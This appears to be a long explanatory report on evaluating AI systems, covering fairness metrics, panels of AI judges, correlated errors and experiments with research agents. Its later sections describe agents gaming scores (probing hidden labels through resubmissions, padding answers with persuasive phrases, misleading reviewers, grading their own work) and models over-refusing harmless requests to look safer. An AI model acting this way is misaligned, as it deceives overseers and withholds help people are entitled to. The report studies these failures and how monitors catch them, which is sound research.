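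Researchers trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much care patients would use, and compared groups on twelve fairness metrics. In the comparison by race, four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight against black people. In a simulation with a very large difference in accuracy between two groups, three metrics still showed no bias, including the difference in how often each group received a positive prediction.

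Choosing which groups to compare can make an algorithm appear biased even when it is not. Meding and Hagendorff gave 100 imaginary people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and by chance the algorithm appeared biased on some of them. The usual remedy is to widen the margins of error as the number of comparisons grows, but someone who wants to hide a gap can then add irrelevant comparisons until it is no longer statistically significant. In the medical data, the model was 12.1 points worse at identifying high users of care in one racial group than in the other, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8 points. After correction for all 134 attributes in the survey, the interval included zero.

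Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show that the choice of model and test data gives similar freedom. They trained four types of model on ten random splits of Boston mortgage data and measured the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20%, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three. But on its best split, its gap was only 6.7%, the smallest of the four. In another test, its gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6% when they applied the model to a different part of Boston.

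This is the winner's error applied to fairness, but searching for a fairer model can also find real improvements. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that when researchers retrain a model on different samples, the gap between groups often varies much more than accuracy does. It measures both on the full population, so the differences between models aren't just due to chance in the test data. Its algorithm stops the search when the estimated gain from another attempt falls below a chosen level.

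US law may push firms towards such searches, because a firm can be liable if it fails to adopt a less discriminatory policy that meets the same business goals (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that such policies can almost always be found in hindsight on a fixed population, but that it is harder to predict how they will perform on other people. An agent should be free to search, but the evaluator should test its chosen model on people whose data the search did not use.

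Meding and Hagendorff recommend naming the groups and justifying the metric before looking at the data. Publishing every metric would expose selective reporting, but they warn that contradictory results may leave readers unsure which to believe. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis, which recalculates the result under many combinations of reasonable choices. The city could then see whether the agent's result is typical or depends on one convenient setting.

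### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A fairness gap measures only the difference between groups, so an agent can close it by harming the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among black patients than among white ones. The developers first lower the risk threshold for flagging black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When they can't lower it further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, they close the remaining gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk.

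Suppose 100 people in each group will develop cancer. The first step raises the number found among black patients from 60 to 70. The second lowers the number among white patients from 80 to 70, so ten more people go undiagnosed and nobody benefits.

Developers can make a group worse off without intending to, because they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness constraint. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model was unsure about it, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is therefore to change some uncertain predictions in each group, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the better-off group lost while the worse-off group gained. They also cite evidence that most fairness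 methods in computer vision closed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

The objection to levelling down is that one group loses and nobody gains. If the city has too few advisers and moves some of their time from group A to group B, group A's loss makes group B's gain possible, so this isn't levelling down. A report that gives only the gap between the groups doesn't show whether a loss helped anyone, so the city should ask for each group's rate separately, before and after the change.

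### Ways to decide under conflict

Suppose the agent offers the city three versions of its form checker. Tool 1 is the one described earlier. Tool 2 flags fewer forms from group B. Tool 3 is the same as Tool 2, except that it misses more mistakes in group A.

| Group A / group B | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forms flagged (FPR) | 20% / 47% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Mistakes missed (FNR) | 30% / 30% | 30% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
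| Flags that are right (PPV) | 60% / 60% | 60% / 71% | 52% / 71% |

Tool 1 satisfies predictive parity, Tool 3 has equal error rates, and Tool 2 satisfies neither. Yet Tool 3 is worse than Tool 2 for group A and no better for group B.

The city could use fixed weights. If it weights the three gaps equally, they add up to 27 points for Tool 1, 31 for Tool 2 and 20 for Tool 3, so the levelled-down Tool 3 comes out best. If it instead counts the residents affected by errors, Tool 1 flags 224 correct forms and misses 144 mistakes, Tool 2 flags 144 and misses 204, and Tool 3 flags 144 and misses 240. Tool 2 is best if the two errors are equally bad, and Tool 1 is best if a missed mistake is twice as bad as a pointless appointment. People may disagree widely about such weights. For predictions of reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as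 bad as a false positive.

A priority order avoids setting exact weights, but it lets the first criterion decide the outcome. Tool 3 wins if equal false-positive rates come first and equal false-negative rates second, while Tool 1 wins if predictive parity comes first, however large its other gaps are. A priority order suits cases where the city would not trade one good for any amount of another.

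Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend floors, or "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum standard for every group. Harming the better-served group doesn't help a system pass. If the city requires the agent to catch at least half of the mistakes and flag at most a quarter of the correct forms in each group, Tools 2 and 3 pass. The count of residents then favours Tool 2 over Tool 3. It can also be impossible to meet every floor at once. If the city required the agent to catch 60% of the mistakes, none of the three tools would pass, and someone would have to decide whether to relax a floor or keep searching.

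The last option is to report the trade-off to a human decision-making body. The evaluator would first remove Tool 3, because Tool 2 is at least as good for both groups. The two remaining tools treat group A identically. In group B, Tool 2 spares 80 people a pointless appointment but lets 60 more mistakes through. Group B's residents would bear both consequences, so they should have a strong say in the choice. A single fairness score would have hidden that choice from them. However, whoever prepares the briefing can influence the decision. An agent that wrote it could leave out Tool 2, so the evaluator should calculate the figures and list every tool that no other tool beats.

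The city would probably do best to set floors for each group, use a count of affected residents to compare the tools that pass, and send close or disputed choices to a human panel. An elected council or a committee that includes residents from both groups should choose the groups, floors and weights, since these are decisions about whose losses matter. The agent and the team credited with its results should not make these decisions. The council or committee should make them before the agent starts, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours which tool. Some trade-offs will appear only later, and for those the panel should publish its reasons and the options it rejected.

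### Conflicts over wellbeing and human authority

Measures of wellbeing can conflict in much the same way. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness criteria based on how much people benefit from a service can be incompatible if they use different baselines. Suppose group A would score 6 out of 10 on wellbeing without the service and could reach 8 with the best possible help, while group B would score 2 and could also reach 8. If the service raises both scores by 1 point, the gains are equal, but group A gets half of its possible improvement and group B gets a sixth. To give both groups half, the service would have to raise A by 1 and B by 3. The groups would then end at 7 and 5, so a city that wanted equal final wellbeing would need a third allocation.

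The conflict between user approval and human authority is different because it isn't mathematically necessary. Residents may prefer an immediate answer, while staff need time to check the agent's advice and overrule it. Faster reviews could improve both approval and staff control. Where the two still conflict, a floor on staff control, such as a rule that staff can stop any decision before it takes effect, would prevent the agent from trading that control for approval. The city would have to test this power by asking staff to stop a sample of decisions and checking whether the agent complies.

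## Experiments with panels of AI judges and combined reward models

The formulas for averaging measures depend on how correlated the errors of real scorers are, and they don't show whether an optimiser will find the errors that the scorers share. Researchers have studied both questions with language models, which make it cheap to add scorers and repeat a test thousands of times. A typical experiment has three steps:

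1. A language model, called the generator, writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. Several learned scorers grade each answer, and a rule such as the mean combines the grades. The scorers are either reward models or judges, which are general language models prompted to grade an answer.
3. The researchers optimise the answers for the combined grade, then grade the results by a better standard that the optimiser never saw.

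Researchers optimise in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely, which can lead it to write new kinds of answers. If the combined grade rises while the better standard falls, the generator is gaming the scorers.

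### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the better standard. This model picked the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those choices, varying only the random seed. In one version, they reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

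The generator then wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Combining five reward models raised the large model's score for the winning answers by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, or about 75% when some choices were reversed. With reversed choices, selecting by the plain mean of the five scores still led to gaming, but selecting by the minimum, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, did not.

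Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced gaming but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the generator's original behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop gaming, and the answers were worse. A fourth reward model helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

The small models learned from the choices of the same large model that later judged the results, so apart from the random reversals, those choices contained no bias for the small models to share. Human raters' choices probably do contain such bias.

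In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the reward models more. They pretrained a model on general text five times, using a different random seed each time, and then trained each of the five models on the scoring task with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two reward models with different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

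In a test on summarising Reddit posts, summaries selected by the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining beat the original generator's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. The choice of rule for combining the scores made little difference.

Reinforcement learning exposed errors that even reward models with different pretraining shared. About half of the answers on a general assistant task became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

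All five reward models gave higher scores for these tricks, so a penalty for disagreement between the models would have done little to discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers far outside the training data, where all the reward models can err in the same direction. This correlated manipulability occurred even though the models often disagreed about ordinary answers.

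### A panel of four judges

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a generator with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Even when the generator judged itself, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what the same training achieved with an answer key.

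With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The generator had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then used a panel of four judges: the generator itself and fixed copies of three models from other developers. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities, which ranks solutions the same way as their geometric mean and so penalises a single very low score. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator again found formulaic wrong solutions, and most of the judges accepted them.

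Giving the judge a small number of correct answers worked better. In a separate test with the self-judging generator, the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%. When the judge had the correct answer, it could reject a persuasive but wrong solution.

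### Audits with a held-out judge and an answer key

Afrin and Shihab tested panels on best-of-n selection with two small generators, SmolLM2 and Qwen. The panels drew on five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A reward model from a fourth family, Llama, was in no panel and served as the better standard. The table shows the results for 200 prompts with 32 answers each, on a standardised scale.

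| Generator and panel | Effective number | Overrating of the winner | Shortfall from the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, one scorer | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, four scorers | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, one scorer | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen, four scorers | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

With four scorers, overrating was 33% lower for SmolLM2 and 46% lower for Qwen, but the shortfall from the best available answer was only 10% and 16% lower. The panel therefore improved the accuracy of the chosen answer's score more than the quality of the answer itself. Afrin and Shihab tested only one panel of four, so these differences may partly reflect which scorers were in it.

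The Llama model is also an imperfect anchor, so its own errors may have made the effective numbers too low or too high.

A second audit avoided this by using mathematics problems with an answer key. A very small generator, whose answers were right about 3% of the time, wrote 32 answers to each problem. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels of the five scorers. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 44 of the 120 test problems. The scorer that had done best on earlier problems picked a right answer for 9 of those 44, and the mean of all five scorers did so for 12.

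The full panel picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the five scorers did on average when working alone (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 5.8 points). It still picked a wrong answer on 32 of the 44 problems where a right one was available. The experiment covered only one task, which had few correct answers, so the gain may differ in size on other tasks.

### How often language models make the same mistake

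In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors directly, without optimising anything. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. The average was 42% among 349 models on 12,032 questions, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

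The effective number of judges can be calculated from another of their tests, but not from agreement on wrong options, which is not the correlation r in the formula. Twenty models from five companies rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65, so the twenty models count as about 1.5 independent judges. The true number may be higher, because the human ratings are imperfect too.

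Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used different models to rank the same applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for every employer, but people whom one model underrates can't count on another model to correct the mistake.

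Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not show which one. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right on more than 99% of questions.

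*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, about 23% would have picked the most common wrong answer to a given question. The actual share varied across questions and was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

The table puts the studies that allow an effective number side by side. For Afrin and Shihab, the correlations follow from their effective numbers.

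| Study | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten, built from small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Twenty, from five companies | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Afrin and Shihab | Two, both based on DeBERTa | 0.72–0.83 | 1.1–1.2 |
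| Afrin and Shihab | Four, from three families | 0.52–0.56 | 1.5–1.6 |

These studies used different tasks and standards, so small differences between rows mean little. But no panel was equivalent to more than four independent judges, and the largest panel was equivalent to fewer than two.

### What makes judges more independent

Different pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, and choosing judges from different companies seems to help a little. In Kim and colleagues' sample of 349 models, agreement on wrong options was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. But two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, still agreed on wrong options about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance.

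Afrin and Shihab's panel of four had a lower average correlation than their DeBERTa pairs, possibly because the panel mixed model families. They did not test a pair from different families, so they draw no conclusion about the cause.

More accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. An evaluator who replaces old judges with newer ones may therefore get better individual judges but a less varied panel.

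Using stronger models can still be worthwhile even if their errors are more correlated. In the simulated job market, employers hired the best-fitting applicants when they used the latest model from each company, although those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Adding weak judges for variety could easily make a panel worse.

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Coste and colleagues saw small gains from using more than four reward models that differed only in their seeds, and the two DeBERTa models counted as barely more than one. The most effective addition in these experiments was a different kind of measure, Rentschler and Roberts' known answers. But a known answer to a mathematics problem measures the target directly, and the imaginary city has no such measure. None of the experiments tested adding an imperfect measure of a different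 kind, such as payment records, to a panel of language models.

### When there is no answer key

Without an answer key, researchers often use a stronger model as the standard, and that model may share the scorers' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded their results with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the scorers. They found more gaming when they instead used a general language model that had not seen that data.

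Kim and colleagues found another distortion when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had given the same wrong answer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Two held-out judges may disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab had two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, score eight answers per prompt. On mathematics problems, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When at least one answer was right, the Llama model ranked a right answer first 73% of the time and the Mistral model 66%. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one model scored highly the other tended to score lower. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions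 about a panel depending on which model served as the standard, and could not tell which was right without an answer key.

The city would have this difficulty if it asked language models to grade its advice letters. It could have outside caseworkers re-examine a small share of cases and give their findings to the judges, as Rentschler and Roberts gave their judges known answers. Their result with answers to 1% of problems is encouraging, but those answers were exact, and caseworkers' findings would not be. Their generator was also far smaller than the models that run research agents, and a stronger one might find the judges' shared weaknesses sooner.

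## Experiments with AI research agents scored on several and hidden measures

The models in those experiments only wrote answers for a panel to grade. A research agent has more ways to raise a score, because it also chooses the data, writes the training code and decides what to try after each result. Anthropic has run two large experiments with such agents. In one, the agents were scored on a single measure, and in the other, on several, plus another that was hidden from them.

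### One measure and unlimited submissions

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the weak teacher that supplied the labels had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80% of the time, a student that reached 75% would score 0.75, because it closed three quarters of the gap. The agents worked on chatbot conversations, where the student had to predict which of two answers people prefer. Their best method scored 0.97, against 0.23 for the humans, but the humans only tuned four published methods, while the agents had a total of 800 hours and could invent their own methods.

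Because submissions were unlimited, the 0.97 may be partly due to feedback leakage. Capping submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very tight, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to the same tricks. Some of the tricks needed few submissions. For example, an agent learned hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, and it did this only for the five answers it was least sure about.

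Wen and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding from the agents' main search because those tasks were too easy to game. In the coding task, the student had to judge whether a program was correct. The researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer. The agents grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. The agents also wrote tests and ran the programs, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

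The shortcuts also worked on a second held-out test set, which contained problems from a well-known mathematics competition and harder coding problems. This is unsurprising, since a model that writes unreliable code for easy problems will probably do the same for hard ones.

A held-out measure would have needed to test something different. For example, the researchers could have scrambled the weak teacher's labels, replaced the student with a model that knew no mathematics, and recorded how far the score fell. The score should fall sharply if the method learns from the teacher or draws on the student's knowledge, but it would stay the same if the method just picks the most frequent answer.

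Wen and colleagues instead recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They tested two methods this way, both found by the agents on the chat data, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. A trick specific to chat data would probably have failed on both, so this is a harder test than the second test set, but it covered only two methods.

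Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that asking the large model only for a one-letter choice between two answers was a poor way to draw out its knowledge. The method may well have been a real improvement for the small models, but neither its score nor the second test set showed that it would bring no clear improvement to the kind of model Anthropic sells.

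### Several measures, a hidden benchmark and an audit

The later experiment applied most of the proposed defences at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to train out of a small model. Each attempt followed the same steps.

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes the short paper that the system will freeze.
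2. One automated monitor checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a larger model. Another rejects the method if the code and the paper differ in any important way.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the model on three to five visible benchmarks and combines the results with a geometric mean. It also rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at academic questions, arithmetic or following instructions.
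5. The agent sees the scores and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

The table gives the best visible score for each fault, as a share of the possible improvement, and the hidden benchmark.

| Fault | Best visible score | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79% | Planted instructions while the model uses tools |
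| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen kind of disguise and a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from a visible benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a visible benchmark |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
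| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Longer conversations built on a false premise |

On all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the visible tests, but some hidden tests were less demanding than others. For privacy and power seeking, the hidden benchmark was another part of a visible benchmark, so it was closer to held-out data than to a held-out measure.

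All ten hidden benchmarks also had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a fix for one of them worked in new circumstances. A model could therefore pass the hidden test on lying under pressure and still lie when instructed to.

It isn't clear how much the agents knew about the hidden tests. The briefing in the paper's main text doesn't mention them, but the briefing template in an appendix includes a note that a separate hidden benchmark will test whether methods generalise. An agent that read this note would have had a reason to look for broader fixes, so part of the success might come from the warning.

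Because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick methods, the most reliable evidence for those methods comes from the audit. In the audit, another language model invents a scenario, talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and tries to provoke the fault. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (most harmful). Models trained with the picked methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

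The audit shared no scenarios with the benchmarks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents and the monitors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies. A flaw that no Claude model detects could therefore pass every automated check in the experiment.

### Social bias and the cost of the fixes

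Social bias is the fault closest to what the city's portfolio measures. The visible tests compared how much agency a model attributes to men and women in reference letters and professional biographies, and checked its writing for racial stereotypes. The agents closed 60% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

As with any fairness gap, a model could also score well here by describing everyone in equally flat terms, which is a form of levelling down. The three capability tests cover academic knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so none of them would detect that the letters had become useless to the people who asked for them.

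Methods could also pass the capability tests despite sizeable losses, even in the skills they covered. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on some test lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count. For all ten faults, the winning method made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of them the loss was 9.5 to 12 points. The model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points in arithmetic, and the one trained against social bias lost 5.

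One would expect this from a search under a pass threshold. If the city set a floor for the share of mistakes its form checker must catch, and tested it on 200 forms, it should expect the agent's best tool to catch just enough mistakes that the test couldn't detect a shortfall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. A larger test would make the floor firmer but slow the search.

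### Comparing agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on each one the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could correct their mistakes after each attempt.

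The geometric mean made this harder for the humans, because an idea that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. On three of the seven faults, including social bias, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. An agent that scores zero can look at the individual benchmarks, find the one that hasn't improved and work on it. The geometric mean therefore stops agents from neglecting a measure but also favors participants who get feedback, so comparisons between a person's single attempt and an agent's hundredth need care.

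### One benchmark compared with several

Because the researchers applied the defences together, the main results can't show how much each one contributed. For example, there were no matching runs without the frozen papers, or with an ordinary average in place of the geometric mean. But Chen and colleagues did test what happens when agents have only one visible benchmark.

The experiments began with prompt injection. A team that saw scores from only one benchmark achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it. On two other benchmarks that had been visible in the main experiment, the team's best method achieved −11.9% and 2.0%, meaning the model became easier to manipulate on the first and barely changed on the second.

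However, the same method closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main experiment had kept hidden. An evaluator who relied on that test alone would have concluded that the method worked in general, because its weakness showed up only on the other two. A single hidden measure can therefore be falsely reassuring even if the agent never learns anything about it.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team worked on a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods.

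| Visible benchmark | Improvement closed on it by the median agent's best method | Average change in the team winner's score on three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The last column is on a scale from 0 to 1. For each winner, results improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on two. In the main experiment, where the agents had worked on several kinds of disguised request at once, the top method did improve on the hidden benchmark.

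This is the most direct evidence in either Anthropic study that several measures protect better than one. But the teams differed in size, and the comparison covers only two faults. It also compares one benchmark with several, so it doesn't show whether five are better than three. The theory of correlated errors suggests that a fourth or fifth similar benchmark would add little. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid similar benchmarks by requiring each one to differ from the others in its subject, the way its data were made, its scorer or its type of conversation.

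### How well the score predicted the audit

A portfolio is useful to an evaluator only if methods that score higher on it are better. Chen and colleagues checked this for two faults by auditing methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each. They excluded methods that had failed the capability check or scored zero. Lower audit ratings are better.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
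|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods achieved most of the improvement. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method gained 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle-ranked method, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The worst deception method produced a model that was significantly more dishonest than the untrained one, although the method's combined score was above zero.

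The flattening has several possible explanations. Once a method satisfied the benchmarks, optimizing for them further may have stopped helping, or small models trained for 30 minutes may have been close to the best they could do. The audit results may also have kept improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. If it is the first, the later part of the search raised the measures without improving the target, and an evaluator could have stopped earlier without losing anything.

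In another of their experiments, the score and the audit disagreed more clearly. They required the agents to propose methods that a language model judged to be novel. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audit than the one found without this requirement, and hardly better than no training. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the audit result improved a lot. Someone who looked only at the scores would have misjudged the requirement's effect in both cases.

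These were single searches, so the pattern may be partly luck. Still, a city redesigning its advice service could copy the check cheaply. Its caseworkers could re-examine claims handled under mid-ranked redesigns as well as the winning one. If residents did no better under the winner than under an average redesign, the city would know that its measures had stopped distinguishing between the two.

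### A trick that raised nine measures out of ten

Chen and colleagues also ran larger searches in which twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once. These ten included deception and sycophancy, as well as harassment and help with self-harm. The agents now worked to raise the audit scores, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

With ten measures, an ordinary geometric mean would give almost every method a score of zero. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean over only the measures that improved and multiplied it by the share of measures that improved. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on five measures and none on the others would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A method that achieved half on only one measure would score 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

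The researchers expected that a model could most easily look safer on every measure by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. So they added a check that rejected any method whose model refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model. The table compares the best method that passed this check on a 32-billion-parameter model with the highest-scoring method that failed it.

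| Share of possible improvement | Best method that passed | Rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 21.6% | 48.0% |
| Help with harmful acts | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected method was ahead on nine of the ten measures. This is an example of correlated manipulability in a real search. Refusing is easy and improves almost any measure of harmful behaviour, so an eleventh or twelfth measure of harm would probably have improved too. The check on refusals exposed the trick because its score gets worse when the agent refuses more. Of the 73 methods rejected in this run, 69 failed that check. In a second run, on a model with 72 billion parameters, every rejected method that outscored the winner had failed it.

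In both runs, the best method that passed the check still refused slightly more on average than the check's limit. It passed because its margin of error just reached that limit. The combined scores may therefore still reflect a little extra refusing.

The same thing happened in the searches with a single jailbreak benchmark. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check on refusals achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

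If the city counted everyone who applied, it would likewise catch a service that turns away its hard cases. Chen and colleagues were able to add their check in advance because refusing is a well-known way to look safe. They had no comparable protection against tricks nobody had thought of.

In a smaller run, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is much more encouraging than Wen and colleagues' attempt at production scale. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that the researchers used for the comparison, so the 65% had no independent check, unlike the results for the small models.

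### How often agents game without being asked

Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) as cheating. Of these, 26 involved unchanged resubmissions, ten involved imitations of a benchmark and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

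Such counts are probably too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents can game scores far more often when they control more of the work. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, each with a score to reach. The instructions neither suggested nor forbade gaming. Every model gamed the score on at least three tasks. The models did so 30.5% of the time on open-ended tasks, such as writing a report or designing an evaluation, and 2.9% of the time on narrow tasks, such as making an encryption program faster.

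In one open-ended task, the agent had to build the test that would certify another model. The scorer accepted whatever result that test reported, and every model that attempted the task graded its own work. In another, the agent had to write summaries, which were scored on how much of a reference text they reproduced. Length was not penalized, so an agent could score well by copying most of the document.

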